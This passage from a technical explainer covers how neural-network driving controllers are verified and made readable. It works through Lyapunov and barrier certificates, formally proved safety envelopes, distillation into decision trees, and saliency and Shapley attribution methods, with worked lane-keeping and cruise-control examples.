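For a car that steers, e² is not a Lyapunov function. A car on the lane centre but pointing left has e² = 0 and is about to drift off, so e² must rise. V has to include the heading ψ as well. For the model car at 2.4 metres per second, with the classical law δ = −0.5e − 0.95ψ and ten commands a second, the small-angle equations give

e⁺ = 0.968e + 0.179ψ

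ψ⁺ = −0.267e + 0.493ψ

and the function

V = 0.5e² + 0.5(e + ψ)²

falls by at least 25% every period. If the car is on the centre line and points 0.1 radians to the left, it moves 1.8 centimetres left in the next tenth of a second. But V drops from 0.005 to 0.0024, because the heading improves by more than the position worsens.

The same function V can certify part of the three-unit network with the hidden fault, which appears only when e exceeds 0.3. V is at least 0.5e², so every state with V below 0.045 has e below 0.3, where the network equals the classical law. The car provably returns to the centre from all those states. When the car is 45 centimetres from the centre and parallel to the lane, V rises from 0.203 to 0.226 in one period, which exposes the fault without simulating the whole departure from the lane. A car that starts parallel at 25 centimetres returns to the centre, but its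 V of 0.0625 puts it outside the proven set, although another choice of V might include it.

### Staying safe without a target

Many driving tasks have no target state. A car behind a lorry only has to avoid hitting it. For such tasks engineers use a barrier function h, which is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it. In discrete time the condition is

h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) for every x with h(x) ≥ 0

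with γ between 0 and 1. If h is not negative now, it is not negative one period later, so the car never leaves the safe set. This doesn't prove that the car gets anywhere. The number γ limits how fast the car may use up its margin. If h is the distance to the edge of the lane and γ is 0.2, a car one metre from the edge may give up 20 centimetres in one period, and a car ten centimetres from it may give up two.

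Li and colleagues give the continuous-time form, which requires the rate of change of h to be at least −αh for some positive α. Unlike the discrete form, it also covers the motion between commands.

The distance to an obstacle is usually a poor barrier function. A car one metre behind another and closing at 20 metres per second has not crashed, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. The safe set must exclude every state from which a crash is unavoidable, and finding such a set takes most of the effort.

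Both kinds of certificate can allow for disturbances. Suppose wind and the slope of the road push the car in the first example sideways by up to one centimetre per period. Then

|e⁺| ≤ 0.92|e| + 0.01

and a car within 12.5 centimetres of the centre stays within 12.5 centimetres, since 0.92 × 12.5 + 1 = 12.5. The proof no longer shows that the car reaches the centre, only that it approaches this band and cannot leave it once inside. A changing path needs a further step, because the target itself moves. Li and colleagues describe a contraction condition for this, which compares two nearby states and shows that the trajectories from them draw together. The verifier then has to cover pairs of states, which doubles the number of variables.

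### Why the last few centimetres are left out

The inequality is hardest to prove close to the target, where the car is in least danger. In the lateral example, V falls by at least 0.15e² per step, which is 0.0015 at ten centimetres, 0.00000015 at one millimetre and zero at the centre. Over a box that contains the centre, the verifier must prove a lower bound of exactly zero on this decrease, and any looseness in its linear bounds makes the result negative. Splitting the box does not fix this, because some piece always contains or touches the centre.

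The network may also steer the car to a point slightly off target. With u = −e + 0.01 the car settles one centimetre to the left, and the bound |u + e| ≤ 0.2|e| fails wherever |e| is under five centimetres. Verifiers therefore often exclude a small ball around the target, prove the decrease outside it, and show separately that a car inside it cannot leave. Here the decrease brings the car into the ball, and the car stays there because a car within five centimetres of the target is within 4.6 centimetres one step later. For lane keeping, this is nearly as good as exact convergence.

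Yang and colleagues remove the offset by having the controller subtract the network's output at the target, so the command there is exactly right whatever the network's weights. They also make the verifier cut its boxes at the target.

### Searching for a certificate

For a simple steering law an engineer can find V by hand, but for a network this is rarely possible. The usual method, counterexample-guided synthesis, trains the controller and the certificate together:

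1. Set up one network for the controller and a formula with adjustable weights for V.
2. Search the box for states that violate the inequality, by starting at many points and following the gradient towards larger violations.
3. Add the states found to the training data.
4. Adjust the controller and V to reduce the violations.
5. Repeat until the search finds nothing, then run a verifier over the whole box.

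Only the last step proves anything, since the search can miss a violation. Yang and colleagues choose a formula for V that satisfies the first Lyapunov condition automatically. One option is

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

where φ is a network, R a trained matrix, I the identity matrix, ε a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ the sum of absolute values. Both terms are zero at the target, and the second is positive everywhere else. The other option drops the network and uses a quadratic function like the one for the model car.

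Training must also favor a large proven region. Otherwise V can grow so large that V < ρ holds almost nowhere, which makes the inequality useless even though it is true.

Some earlier methods called an exact solver inside the training loop, which limited them to simple controllers. Yang and colleagues found that the gradient search, which takes less compute, was enough during training, with one rigorous check at the end. This let them certify controllers that work from an estimate of the state, as many vehicle controllers must. A second network computes the estimate from sensor readings. The proof has to track the estimation error along with the state, which doubles the number of variables. They demonstrated this on a pendulum and on a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) moving in a vertical plane. The proofs account for uncertainty only in the initial state and its estimate, not for the continuing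 sensor noise that every car has.

### Training a network that is easy to verify

A network can pass a counterexample search and still be hard to verify, because the search tests single states while the verifier must bound the output over whole boxes of states. For example, take the two-unit network for u = −x and add two units that cancel, 10 max(0, x + 0.5) and −10 max(0, x + 0.5), which leave the commands unchanged. To find an upper bound over [−1, 1], linear relaxation replaces max(0, x + 0.5) with a line above it in the first added unit and a line below it in the second. Even with a well-chosen slope for the lower line, the added units no longer cancel and raise the bound by 3.75 at every x, although u only ranges from −1 to 1. Counterexample training does not penalize such weights because they don't change the command at any state.

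Certified training minimises the verifier's bound directly. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses linear bounds, which gradient descent can tighten because they are differentiable in the network's weights. A single bound over the whole region would be far too loose, so the method covers the region with boxes and bounds each one separately. After each pass through the boxes, it halves every box whose bound still fails, so difficult areas end up with many small boxes. It cuts each box along the variable that lowers the training loss most. The final verifier starts from the same boxes and is still necessary, because training can finish with some of them unproven.

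Compared with Yang and colleagues' method, verification time for the flat quadrotor fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds when the controller had the full state, and the proven region was 16 times larger. When the controller had an estimated state, the time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours and the region was 164 times larger. Li and colleagues, whose group shares members with this one, report a smaller, fivefold speed-up for the quadrotor.

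If the reported region sizes are volumes, the large gains correspond to much smaller increases in each direction. The quadrotor has six state variables: two for position, one for tilt, and their three rates of change. A 16-fold gain in six dimensions means the region extends about 1.6 times as far in each direction, and a 164-fold gain in twelve dimensions means about 1.5 times as far.

These results are still relevant to cars. A car that keeps its lane at constant speed has two state variables, and a model with tyre forces adds two more, for sideways speed and turning rate. The method has already handled systems with as many dimensions as a lane-keeping controller that takes these variables as input, but a camera image has far more.

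### An envelope that people can read

A person can also supply the certificate. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, starts from a control envelope, a rule that defines which commands are safe in each state without choosing among them. Someone first proves the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that control continuous motion, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks each step of the proof. The paper's method, VerSAILLE, then turns the envelope into a condition on the network alone: in every state of the safe set, the network's command must lie inside the envelope. If this condition holds, the envelope's safety proof also applies to the network, for unlimited time.

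Their cruise-control example has a lead car at constant speed. Let p be the gap, v its rate of change (negative when the gap is closing), a the relative acceleration (positive when it opens the gap), B the strongest braking and T the longest time between commands. The safe set is

p > 0 and v² ≤ 2Bp

In words, the distance the car needs to match the lead car's speed, v²/2B, fits into the gap. The function 2Bp − v² acts as a barrier function, and a driving instructor could follow it. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits another acceleration a if enough room would remain one period later:

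(v + Ta)² < 2B(p + Tv + ½T²a)

A further clause rules out a collision partway through the control period. If the braking deceleration B is 8 metres per second squared and the period T is a tenth of a second, a car closing at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to brake. It may hold its speed at a gap of 40 metres, because 38 will be left after one period, but it has to brake at 26 metres, because holding speed would leave 24.

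Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot handle the square of v directly. The Mosaic algorithm encloses the curve between straight pieces and divides the problem into linear queries over non-overlapping input regions, which an existing verifier can check. If the verifier reports a violation at some point, an exact solver can decide whether it is real or an artefact of the straight pieces, because the network follows a single linear law in some region around that point. The combined method is sound, and for ReLU networks it is also complete, meaning that given enough time it always correctly determines whether the condition holds.

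The team trained one network with two layers of 64 units and one with four such layers. Each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds. The larger network failed because it gave unsafe commands on about 3% of its inputs, and some of those commands led to crashes in simulation. Because Mosaic returns every violating region instead of one example, the team could retrain the network with about 13% of the runs starting in those regions. After two rounds, the network was safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with v between −2 and 0.1, where an emergency-braking backup can take over.

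Teuber and colleagues also tried four reachability tools on 0.009% of the state space that their own tool covers. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety over a time horizon of 0.1 seconds, and the other three returned "unknown". Their own tool took 124 seconds to prove safety for the full space over an unlimited time horizon. The comparison is lopsided because the hand-proved envelope already accounted for the plant's dynamics, but it does show how much that proof helps.

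The example is easier than real traffic because its lead car never brakes, which removes the main danger of following. The lead car in the five-second competition benchmark does brake. The team also chose an odd value for B, 100, which in metres and seconds would be more than ten times what ordinary tyres allow. The method depends on neither choice, but handling a braking lead car would require a new envelope and a new proof.

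They also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It completed 30,000 evaluation steps without a crash, but verification then found potentially unsafe commands across large parts of the input space. Tests that drew the wind uniformly at random almost never produced the dangerous sequences of gusts.

A readable envelope partly explains the controller. If the car brakes at 26 metres, an engineer can say that it had to because holding speed would have left a metre too little room. The inequality behind this explanation holds for every state in the proven set, including those nobody has tested. But it explains only why braking was necessary, not how the weights produced the command. If the car brakes at 60 metres, where the envelope also permits holding speed, the envelope does not explain why it braked.

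### Waypoints for an off-road vehicle

Steering makes the envelope harder to write. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, worked on a Polaris MRZR, an off-road vehicle that the US Army uses for autonomy research. The controller has to bring the vehicle to a given point with a given heading without exceeding a speed limit. The team wanted to prove which states make this possible and which commands keep it possible.

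With position and velocity as coordinates, the formulas were so large that computer algebra software spent hours trying to simplify them. The team then described the vehicle by the centres of the tightest left and right turns it can make. A state is safe if the vehicle points within 90 degrees of the desired heading, the left centre lies outside a region near the waypoint, and the right centre lies outside that region's mirror image. Most of the first region's boundary is a circular arc with a radius of twice the minimum turning radius, because the vehicle's tightest left circle must not overlap the right-hand circle that leads into the waypoint. If the circles overlapped, the vehicle could not turn out of one and into the other.

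The team proved two theorems in KeYmaera X. The first is that a safe command keeps the vehicle in a safe state. The second is that in every safe state, the vehicle either has reached the waypoint or has a safe command available. Without the second guarantee, the vehicle could drive into a state where the envelope permits no command.

The readable description also helped with training. The team rewarded the network based on how far the two turning centres were from where they should be at the waypoint, which combines errors in position and heading into one number. An early version of the safe set ruled out too many of the waypoints that the vehicle's planner produced. Because the conditions were readable, the team could see what to relax and then prove the new version. They suspect it is still stricter than necessary.

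No proof covers the network itself, which has three hidden layers of 96, 32 and 16 units. Instead, a monitor uses the envelope to check each command as the vehicle drives, so the certificate serves as a runtime guard. The monitor worked in a simple simulation, but the team could not yet use it on the real MRZR because the proof assumes that the steering responds instantly.

### The price of unlimited time

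The waypoint proof took several person-months, and the team doubted that the same manual approach would extend to models with several wheels, friction and delayed steering. Training a certificate avoids most of that work, but the verifier still has to check the entire region. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 270 units. Proof by Lyapunov and barrier functions is therefore still limited by network size, as reachability analysis is. It removes the time limit of reachability analysis but requires finding an invariant set.

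The proven set may also be much smaller than the set of states from which the car is safe. If an engineer treats every state outside the proven set as dangerous, the car will drive too cautiously, as the MRZR team found with its waypoints. A neural network for V can fit the shape of the true safe set more closely than a quadratic can, so the proven set may be larger. But the safety argument then depends on two networks that nobody can interpret, the controller and V, instead of one. An engineer can evaluate V at any state to check whether the car is inside the proven set, but can't tell from the result which feature of the situation puts it there.

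For a controller with a few physical inputs, a quadratic V or a hand-written envelope is worth trying first, even if the certified region is smaller, because an outside reviewer can read the safety rule and dispute it, for example by asking what happens when the lead car brakes. A neural certificate gives the reviewer no readable rule to dispute, though they can still rerun the verifier and examine the specification and plant equations.

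## Replacing or approximating the network with a readable controller

A readable safety envelope still leaves the network inside it unreadable, and some researchers think a safety-critical controller should itself be readable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm, and that developers should instead design models people can interpret from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that developers should use a black box for a high-stakes decision only if they absolutely have to, and that it is unclear whether they ever do. It adds that most never try to build an interpretable alternative.

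The same reasoning applies to cars. If a simpler surrogate controller always gives the same commands as the network, it can replace the network; otherwise, it is a wrong explanation of the network wherever the two differ. But Rudin's examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, where a model usually makes one decision at a time, whereas a steering controller makes ten or more a second in a closed loop. Only experiments can show whether a readable controller steers as well as a network.

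In most of these experiments, researchers train a network first and then distil it, which means fitting a tree or a short program to its commands. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, justify the extra step by arguing that networks do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent better controllers. One of their tests was cart-pole, a standard benchmark in which the controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. A tree distilled from a network scored 200 out of 200, while a method that trained a tree without a network to copy scored 104 after 200,000 runs.

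### How VIPER copies a network

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules. Each internal node compares an input with a threshold, such as whether the car is more than 0.2 metres left of the lane centre, and each leaf holds a command.

A readable controller can be built by fitting a decision tree to recordings of the network driving, but these recordings, like those of attentive human drivers, lack the states that small errors lead to. VIPER, an algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, therefore lets the tree drive and trains it on the actions the network would take in the states the tree reaches.

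1. Let the network control the system in simulation and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the command the network would give there, and add it to the data.
3. Weight each state by what the worst possible command would cost there.
4. Draw a training set from the data, picking states in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it.
5. Let this tree control the system, record the states it reaches, and go back to step 2.
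6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward the network would collect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total if the controller first gives command a and the network then takes over. On a wide, empty road, one wrong steering command costs almost nothing because the network can correct it a tenth of a second later. Next to a concrete barrier, the same command may forfeit all the reward for the rest of the drive. The weights make the tree-fitting algorithm spend its branches on states like the second one. In the video game Pong, with seven numbers as input instead of the screen image, a tree fitted without weights needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, and VIPER needed 769.

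### Proofs about the tree

The team proved the strongest property for a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that scored a perfect 250 in tests. Both the tree and the ball's motion follow a linear rule within each region of states, so the closed loop does too, and Z3, an off-the-shelf solver, can analyze it exactly. The team used Z3 to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same guarantee then applies from the ball's new position, so the controller never loses.

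Z3 found a counterexample instead. When the ball starts near the side of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. The team traced the failure to a region where the tree gave a clearly poor command, and added one node at the top of the tree that gives a safer command there. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked. Every check took under five seconds. Nobody could have repaired a network by hand like this. The original network did not fail from that starting state, but the team could not tell whether it failed from another.

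The cart-pole proofs are weaker. A three-node decision tree, with one comparison and two possible commands, kept the pole up in every test run. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove, using a linear approximation of the motion, that the pole stays up for the first ten steps of a 200-step run.

Neither this network nor its tree was stable in the strict sense of bringing the pole upright, because the reward only required that the pole not fall. To get a stability proof, Bastani and colleagues distilled a second tree, with linear formulas at its leaves, from a classical optimal controller rather than from the network. They found a Lyapunov function for this tree in 3.9 seconds, but the certified region is only guaranteed to include states within 0.03 of the target in each variable.

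### Tilted cuts, programs and very small networks

An ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time, so it can only split the state space parallel to the axes and has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. Steering depends on offset and heading together, so its boundaries are usually diagonal.

A soft decision tree compares a weighted sum of all the inputs at each node and outputs a probability of taking each branch. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla et al., 2020) tests both soft and ordinary trees on mountain car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A soft tree with 190 parameters performed nearly as well as a network with 1,419. Ordinary trees with seven or more levels matched or slightly beat the network, but needed at least 330 parameters.

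Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, kept ordinary trees but put a linear rule in front to choose which tree handles a given state. For cart-pole, training reduced the whole controller to one line:

if 2.18x + 7.22v + 20.64θ + 25.33ω > −1, push right; otherwise push left

where x and v are the cart's position and speed, θ is the pole's angle and ω the rate at which that angle changes. This is a classical feedback law with a switch at the end, and a control engineer can discuss each of its four gains. The mixtures stay within reach of Z3, although checking ten steps of cart-pole took up to 12 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight.

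Programs can express more than trees. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) searched for short steering and acceleration programs that imitate a network in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The programs steered more smoothly than the network. On a track that neither was trained on, the network crashed before finishing a lap, but the program did not. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) added braking, and reports that on two of its tracks, the method used to train the comparison network could not reliably produce a network that finished a lap.

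*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) proposes a simpler explanation than readability for why the programs transfer better to new tracks. The networks complete laps faster on their training tracks, and a slower car copes more easily with sharper turns on a new one. If this explanation is right, a network trained to drive more slowly should transfer as well as the program, and the original comparison is weak evidence that readability improves transfer.

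Lechner and colleagues kept a network but made it very small. Their 2020 lane-keeping controller has 19 neurons, with wiring modeled on the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes how sensory neurons feed intermediate neurons, which exchange signals with command neurons, and the command neurons drive the motor neurons. Most possible connections are missing, and each neuron follows a differential equation.

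Nineteen neurons are few enough to study one by one. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) did this for a network of the same type in lane following, using decision trees to relate each neuron's response to the car's state. One neuron, for example, provided finer control when the car was to the right of the lane centre. But a convolutional network processes the camera image before it reaches the 19 neurons, and its output is no easier to interpret than that of other image networks. Later work on compact designs often has an aim other than interpretability. *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (2025), for example, places the 19-neuron controller among designs meant for devices with limited computing power.

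### Exact conversion to a tree

Since a ReLU network is linear within each region, someone can in principle write it out as a tree without any approximation. The three-unit steering network with the hidden fault becomes

if e ≤ 0.3: δ = −0.5e − 0.95ψ

if e > 0.3: δ = 1.5e − 0.95ψ − 0.6

Because the coefficient of e in the second line is positive, the controller steers further left when the car is already too far left. Anyone who knows the sign convention can see the mistake. A tree distilled from drives that stayed within 30 centimetres of the lane centre would contain only the first line.

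*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) automates this for networks that choose from a fixed list of commands. Starting from the whole input space, the algorithm looks for a unit that could be either on or off in the current region and splits the region there. Once every unit's status is fixed, it splits further wherever either of two commands could have the highest output. It creates a leaf when only one command can. At each step, it uses linear programs to find branches that contain no states and removes them from the tree.

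The tree is used only for verification, and the network remains the controller. In step-by-step reachability analysis, the tree was up to 21 times faster to verify than the network on mountain car and up to twice as fast on cart-pole, and the advantage grew with the number of layers. But both forms can be too hard for the solver. When the whole mountain-car problem was posed as a single formula, the solver ran for more than 60,000 seconds on anything longer than 38 steps for a network with just one hidden unit, and it reached 64 steps with the equivalent three-leaf tree.

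The size of the tree depends heavily on the number of inputs. In the worst-case bound, a hidden layer of n units multiplies the size by nᵈ/d!, where d is the number of inputs. For a layer of 64 units, this factor is about 2,000 with two inputs and about 700,000 with four. Actual trees are far smaller but not necessarily readable, since each comparison involves a weighted sum of all the inputs. The method also does not cover continuous steering, where each leaf would have to hold a formula instead of a command, as in the two-line example.

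### Which controller drives

If a surrogate learned from the network replaces it in the vehicle, a proof about the surrogate applies directly to the deployed controller, under the assumed plant model. If the network still drives and the surrogate only describes it, the proof applies to the network only with a bound on how far the network's commands can differ from the surrogate's.

Take the lateral example again, e⁺ = e + 0.1u, in which the network commands a sideways speed u. Let the surrogate be u = −e, which gives e⁺ = 0.9e and provably brings the car to the centre. The network commands u = −e + η instead, where η is its departure from the surrogate, so

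e⁺ = 0.9e + 0.1η

Suppose |η| ≤ ε in every state. Then |e⁺| ≤ 0.9|e| + 0.1ε, and applying this k times gives

|eₖ| ≤ 0.9ᵏ|e₀| + 0.1ε(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ᵏ⁻¹) = 0.9ᵏ|e₀| + (1 − 0.9ᵏ)ε

The first term decays to zero and the second approaches ε, so the error settles within ε. If the two controllers never differ by more than 5 centimetres per second, a car that starts 50 centimetres off centre is within 6 centimetres of it after four seconds. No smaller bound is possible in general, because a constant difference of ε leaves the car exactly ε metres off centre.

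The error also depends on the surrogate's own stability. For a loop e⁺ = ae + bη, with a between 0 and 1, b positive and the mismatch η at most ε in magnitude, the error e settles within bε/(1 − a). A sluggish surrogate with a = 0.99 and b = 0.1 would allow an error of up to 10ε.

For a small network, a network verifier can compute ε by bounding the difference between the network and the surrogate's formula over each leaf of the tree. This is easier than reachability analysis because it does not require modeling the plant or its behavior over time. The Lyapunov proof for this lateral example relied on such a bound. For networks that steer from camera images, researchers have so far obtained only statistical bounds on the mismatch. If the only commands are "left" and "right", any mismatch reverses the command, so the surrogate must agree with the network everywhere. Exact conversion guarantees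 this agreement.

Most distillation papers instead report average fidelity, the share of states in which student and teacher give the same command. Suppose the network agrees with u = −e on 99% of the range from one metre left to one metre right of the centre. In the remaining 1%, a strip between 30 and 32 centimetres left of the centre, the network commands no sideways motion. A car that starts 34 centimetres left of the centre moves to 30.6 centimetres in one step and stays there. A car that starts at 50 centimetres steps over the strip and returns to the centre, so a test from there would miss the problem.

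Averaged over the whole range, the mismatch is about 3 millimetres per second. Using this average as ε would give an error bound of 3 millimetres, but the true error is a hundred times larger. It could be larger still, because 99% agreement does not limit what the network does in the remaining 1%. At ten commands a second, the two controllers would disagree on an average of six commands a minute.

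Bastani and colleagues give an example in which average fidelity ranks two students in the wrong order. In a row of positions, a side turning near the left end leads to a large reward, and the right end has a slightly smaller one. The teacher starts in the middle, goes left and takes the turning. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the turning, but earns nothing. A student that always goes right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, but earns nearly as much as the teacher.

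High average fidelity is not necessary for good performance either. In experiments by Vasic and colleagues, a VIPER tree that matched its cart-pole teacher 97% of the time still got the maximum score. On a simulated moon landing, the network scored 191, the best VIPER tree about 215 and the best mixture over 260. Those students were better controllers than the network, but an explanation based on them would not describe the network.

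### What readability costs

The evidence on lost performance depends on the task, and above all on whether the commands are discrete or continuous.

| Task | Commands | Readable controller | Compared with a network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2 | tree, 3 nodes | same perfect score | Bastani and colleagues |
| Pong, 7 numerical inputs | 3 | tree, 769 nodes | same perfect score | Bastani and colleagues |
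| Car racing from pixels, 3 tracks | 12 | tree, 20 levels | equal | Dahlin and colleagues |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | continuous | tree, 9,757 nodes | 4,014 against 4,189 points | Bastani and colleagues |

The car-racing result is weaker than it appears, although it looks the most relevant. Every run on a given track started from the same point, and the frames used to check the tree came from the same drives as the training frames, so the tree may largely have memorised three tracks. Each comparison in the tree also tests the brightness of only one pixel, so a person can follow the path to a command without learning anything about the road. The soft trees, which combine pixels, could not complete the task.

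An ordinary decision tree needs many leaves to approximate continuous steering because each leaf holds one command for a rectangle of states. For example, the classical law δ = −0.5e − 0.95ψ gives commands from about −15 to 15 degrees for offsets up to 25 centimetres and heading errors up to 0.14 radians (8 degrees). If a tree must stay within one degree of this law, the law can vary by at most two degrees across each rectangle. The largest such rectangle measures 3.5 centimetres by one degree of heading, so the tree needs at least 219 leaves to cover the range. Halving the tolerance quadruples this to 874. At the one-degree tolerance, a tree that can compare the sum 0.5e + 0.95ψ with a threshold needs only 15 leaves, and one with linear formulas at its leaves needs just one.

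Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, used such a sum to distil a network into a decision tree. The network has two layers of 256 units and balances a pole with a continuously variable force. The tree has at most seven levels and takes the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity as an extra input. It kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs, matching the network's 100% success rate. But the tree can only choose from a fixed set of force levels, so it switches rapidly between pushing left and right, and the pole sways where the network held it almost still.

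Al-Tamari and Kadour acknowledge that this chatter could cause severe wear on real hardware, although task success doesn't measure it. They suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter, but that would add delay, and the filtered controller would need new tests and a new proof. Their claim to have proved that the swaying stays bounded is too strong, because it rests on simulated runs. The paper reports a sway of about 0.5 radians either way, which cannot be right, since a run counts as failed beyond 0.21 radians.

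Trees with linear formulas at their leaves avoid steps in the output within each region. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) trains such trees directly by trial and error, without a network to copy. On four simulated driving tasks, the trees matched the alternatives or beat them by up to 33%. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), which describes an earlier version, lists the tasks as keeping a lane, driving around a ring with one lane or several, and driving a figure of eight. These results support Rudin's position better than any distillation study does, because they suggest that driving tasks of this size didn't need a black box.

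How large a tree can get while staying readable depends partly on what the reader wants from it. Vasic and colleagues think a person can easily simulate and understand a model with few inputs and up to about ten levels. An investigator who wants to know why the car braked at a certain moment only has to follow one decision through at most ten comparisons, which is easy. But a ten-level tree can have 1,024 leaves, and a reviewer checking all of them at a minute each would need 17 hours. The half-cheetah tree has 4,879 leaves, which would take 81 hours. A tree that size may still be much easier for a solver to check than a network, so it can be useful for verification even if it is too large to read.

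Pruning can make a large tree readable again. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shrinks trees for systems with finitely many states and known probabilities, and guarantees that performance falls by no more than a chosen ε. This ε limits the loss in the final result, such as the probability of reaching the goal, not the difference between commands. In one example, a robot on a slippery grid has to reach a repair site without hitting an obstacle. The exact tree has 33 nodes. Dropping choices that make no difference leaves 21, and allowing the probability of success to fall by up to 0.001 leaves five, which a person can remember as "up to the edge, right to the edge, then down".

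The five-node tree is shorter because it allows some extra risk of sliding into an obstacle. For a car, one additional failure in a thousand attempts at a common manoeuvre would be far too many. The same guarantee lets the tool cut any case that arises in fewer than one run in a thousand, including those where the wrong command is always fatal, which are the cases a safety reviewer most wants to see in the tree.

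There is a strong case for using a readable controller for lane keeping from a few physical measurements. Linear feedback laws and small trees with linear leaves work well enough for this task that anyone who prefers a network should have to show what it adds. However, no one has yet produced a readable controller that drives from camera images on real roads. Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest leaving perception to a network and using a distilled tree as a safety layer for path planning. A reviewer could then read the braking rule, but would have to trust the perception network's estimate of the distance to the car in front.

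## Explaining the decisions of the network that drives

No readable controller is available to replace a network that drives from camera images, and some engineers doubt that one would be worth building. Bojarski and colleagues gave PilotNet no hand-designed internal stages because they had seen the interfaces between such stages fail to pass on information that later stages needed. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, cite an earlier design in which a network first estimated quantities that people can name, such as lane curvature and the distance to the car ahead, and a simple controller used them to steer. This intermediate step reduced control accuracy by 40% or more.

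The alternative is to keep the network and explain what it does. Engineers want explanations to help them find faults that don't show up in ordinary driving. People who supervise a car want them so they can anticipate its mistakes, and Kim and Canny add passengers, insurers and the police to this audience. An engineer can spend an afternoon rerunning a puzzling stop, but a supervising driver has only a few seconds to take in an explanation.

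### Scores for each input

An attribution method gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one output. The simplest score is the gradient, the change in the steering command per unit change in the input. For the classical law δ = −0.5e − 0.95ψ, the gradient with respect to the offset e is −0.5 radians per metre whether the car is 1 or 25 centimetres from the lane centre. The gradient therefore measures how sensitive the command is to the offset, but doesn't show how much of the present command is due to it. For a camera image, each pixel gets a score, and a plot of these scores is called a saliency map.

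Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the command itself among the inputs. The user first picks a baseline, for instance a car that is centred and parallel to the lane. Let v(S) be the command when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

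where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words, switch the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, note how far the command moves when input i switches, and average over all possible orders. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the actual command and the baseline command.

When the three-unit network with the hidden fault drives a car that is 45 centimetres left of centre and parallel to the lane, the offset gets a score of 4.3 degrees to the left and the heading gets zero. An engineer who sees that an offset to the left produces steering to the left has found the fault. At 25 centimetres, the offset gets 7.2 degrees to the right, which is correct, and the scores give no sign of the fault that begins at 30 centimetres. Attributions can show why a controller went wrong in a state that an engineer has already chosen to examine, but they don't identify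 which states to examine.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. The hallway car's 21 lidar distances form 2²¹ sets, so explaining a single steering command takes about two million runs of the network. For images, tools have to sample the sets or treat whole patches of pixels as one input.

### Saliency maps for PilotNet

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, used a cheaper method that could run on the test car's own computer. PilotNet's five convolutional layers each produce feature maps, grids of activations that correspond to places in the image. The method combines them as follows:

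1. Average the feature maps within each layer.
2. Enlarge the average of the top layer to the size of the layer below.
3. Multiply the two averages point by point.
4. Repeat the enlarging and multiplying down to the input image, and scale the result to lie between 0 and 1.

A place in the image gets a high value on the map only if the network's activations there are strong at every level. The maps highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars, but not a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. On a street without markings, they highlighted the parked cars along its edge. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a type that, as far as the team knew, had never appeared in the training data.

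The team tested whether the highlighted regions affect the steering, because highlights can look sensible to a person even if they have nothing to do with it. They widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels and shifted only these widened regions sideways. Across 200 images, the median steering output changed in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

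This is good evidence that the highlighted regions contain what the network uses to steer, but widening the regions makes the evidence less precise. A line one pixel wide becomes a band 61 pixels wide, and a large region may change the steering just because it covers much of the picture. A comparison with randomly placed regions of the same size would have shown whether the effect came from the regions' content or their size.

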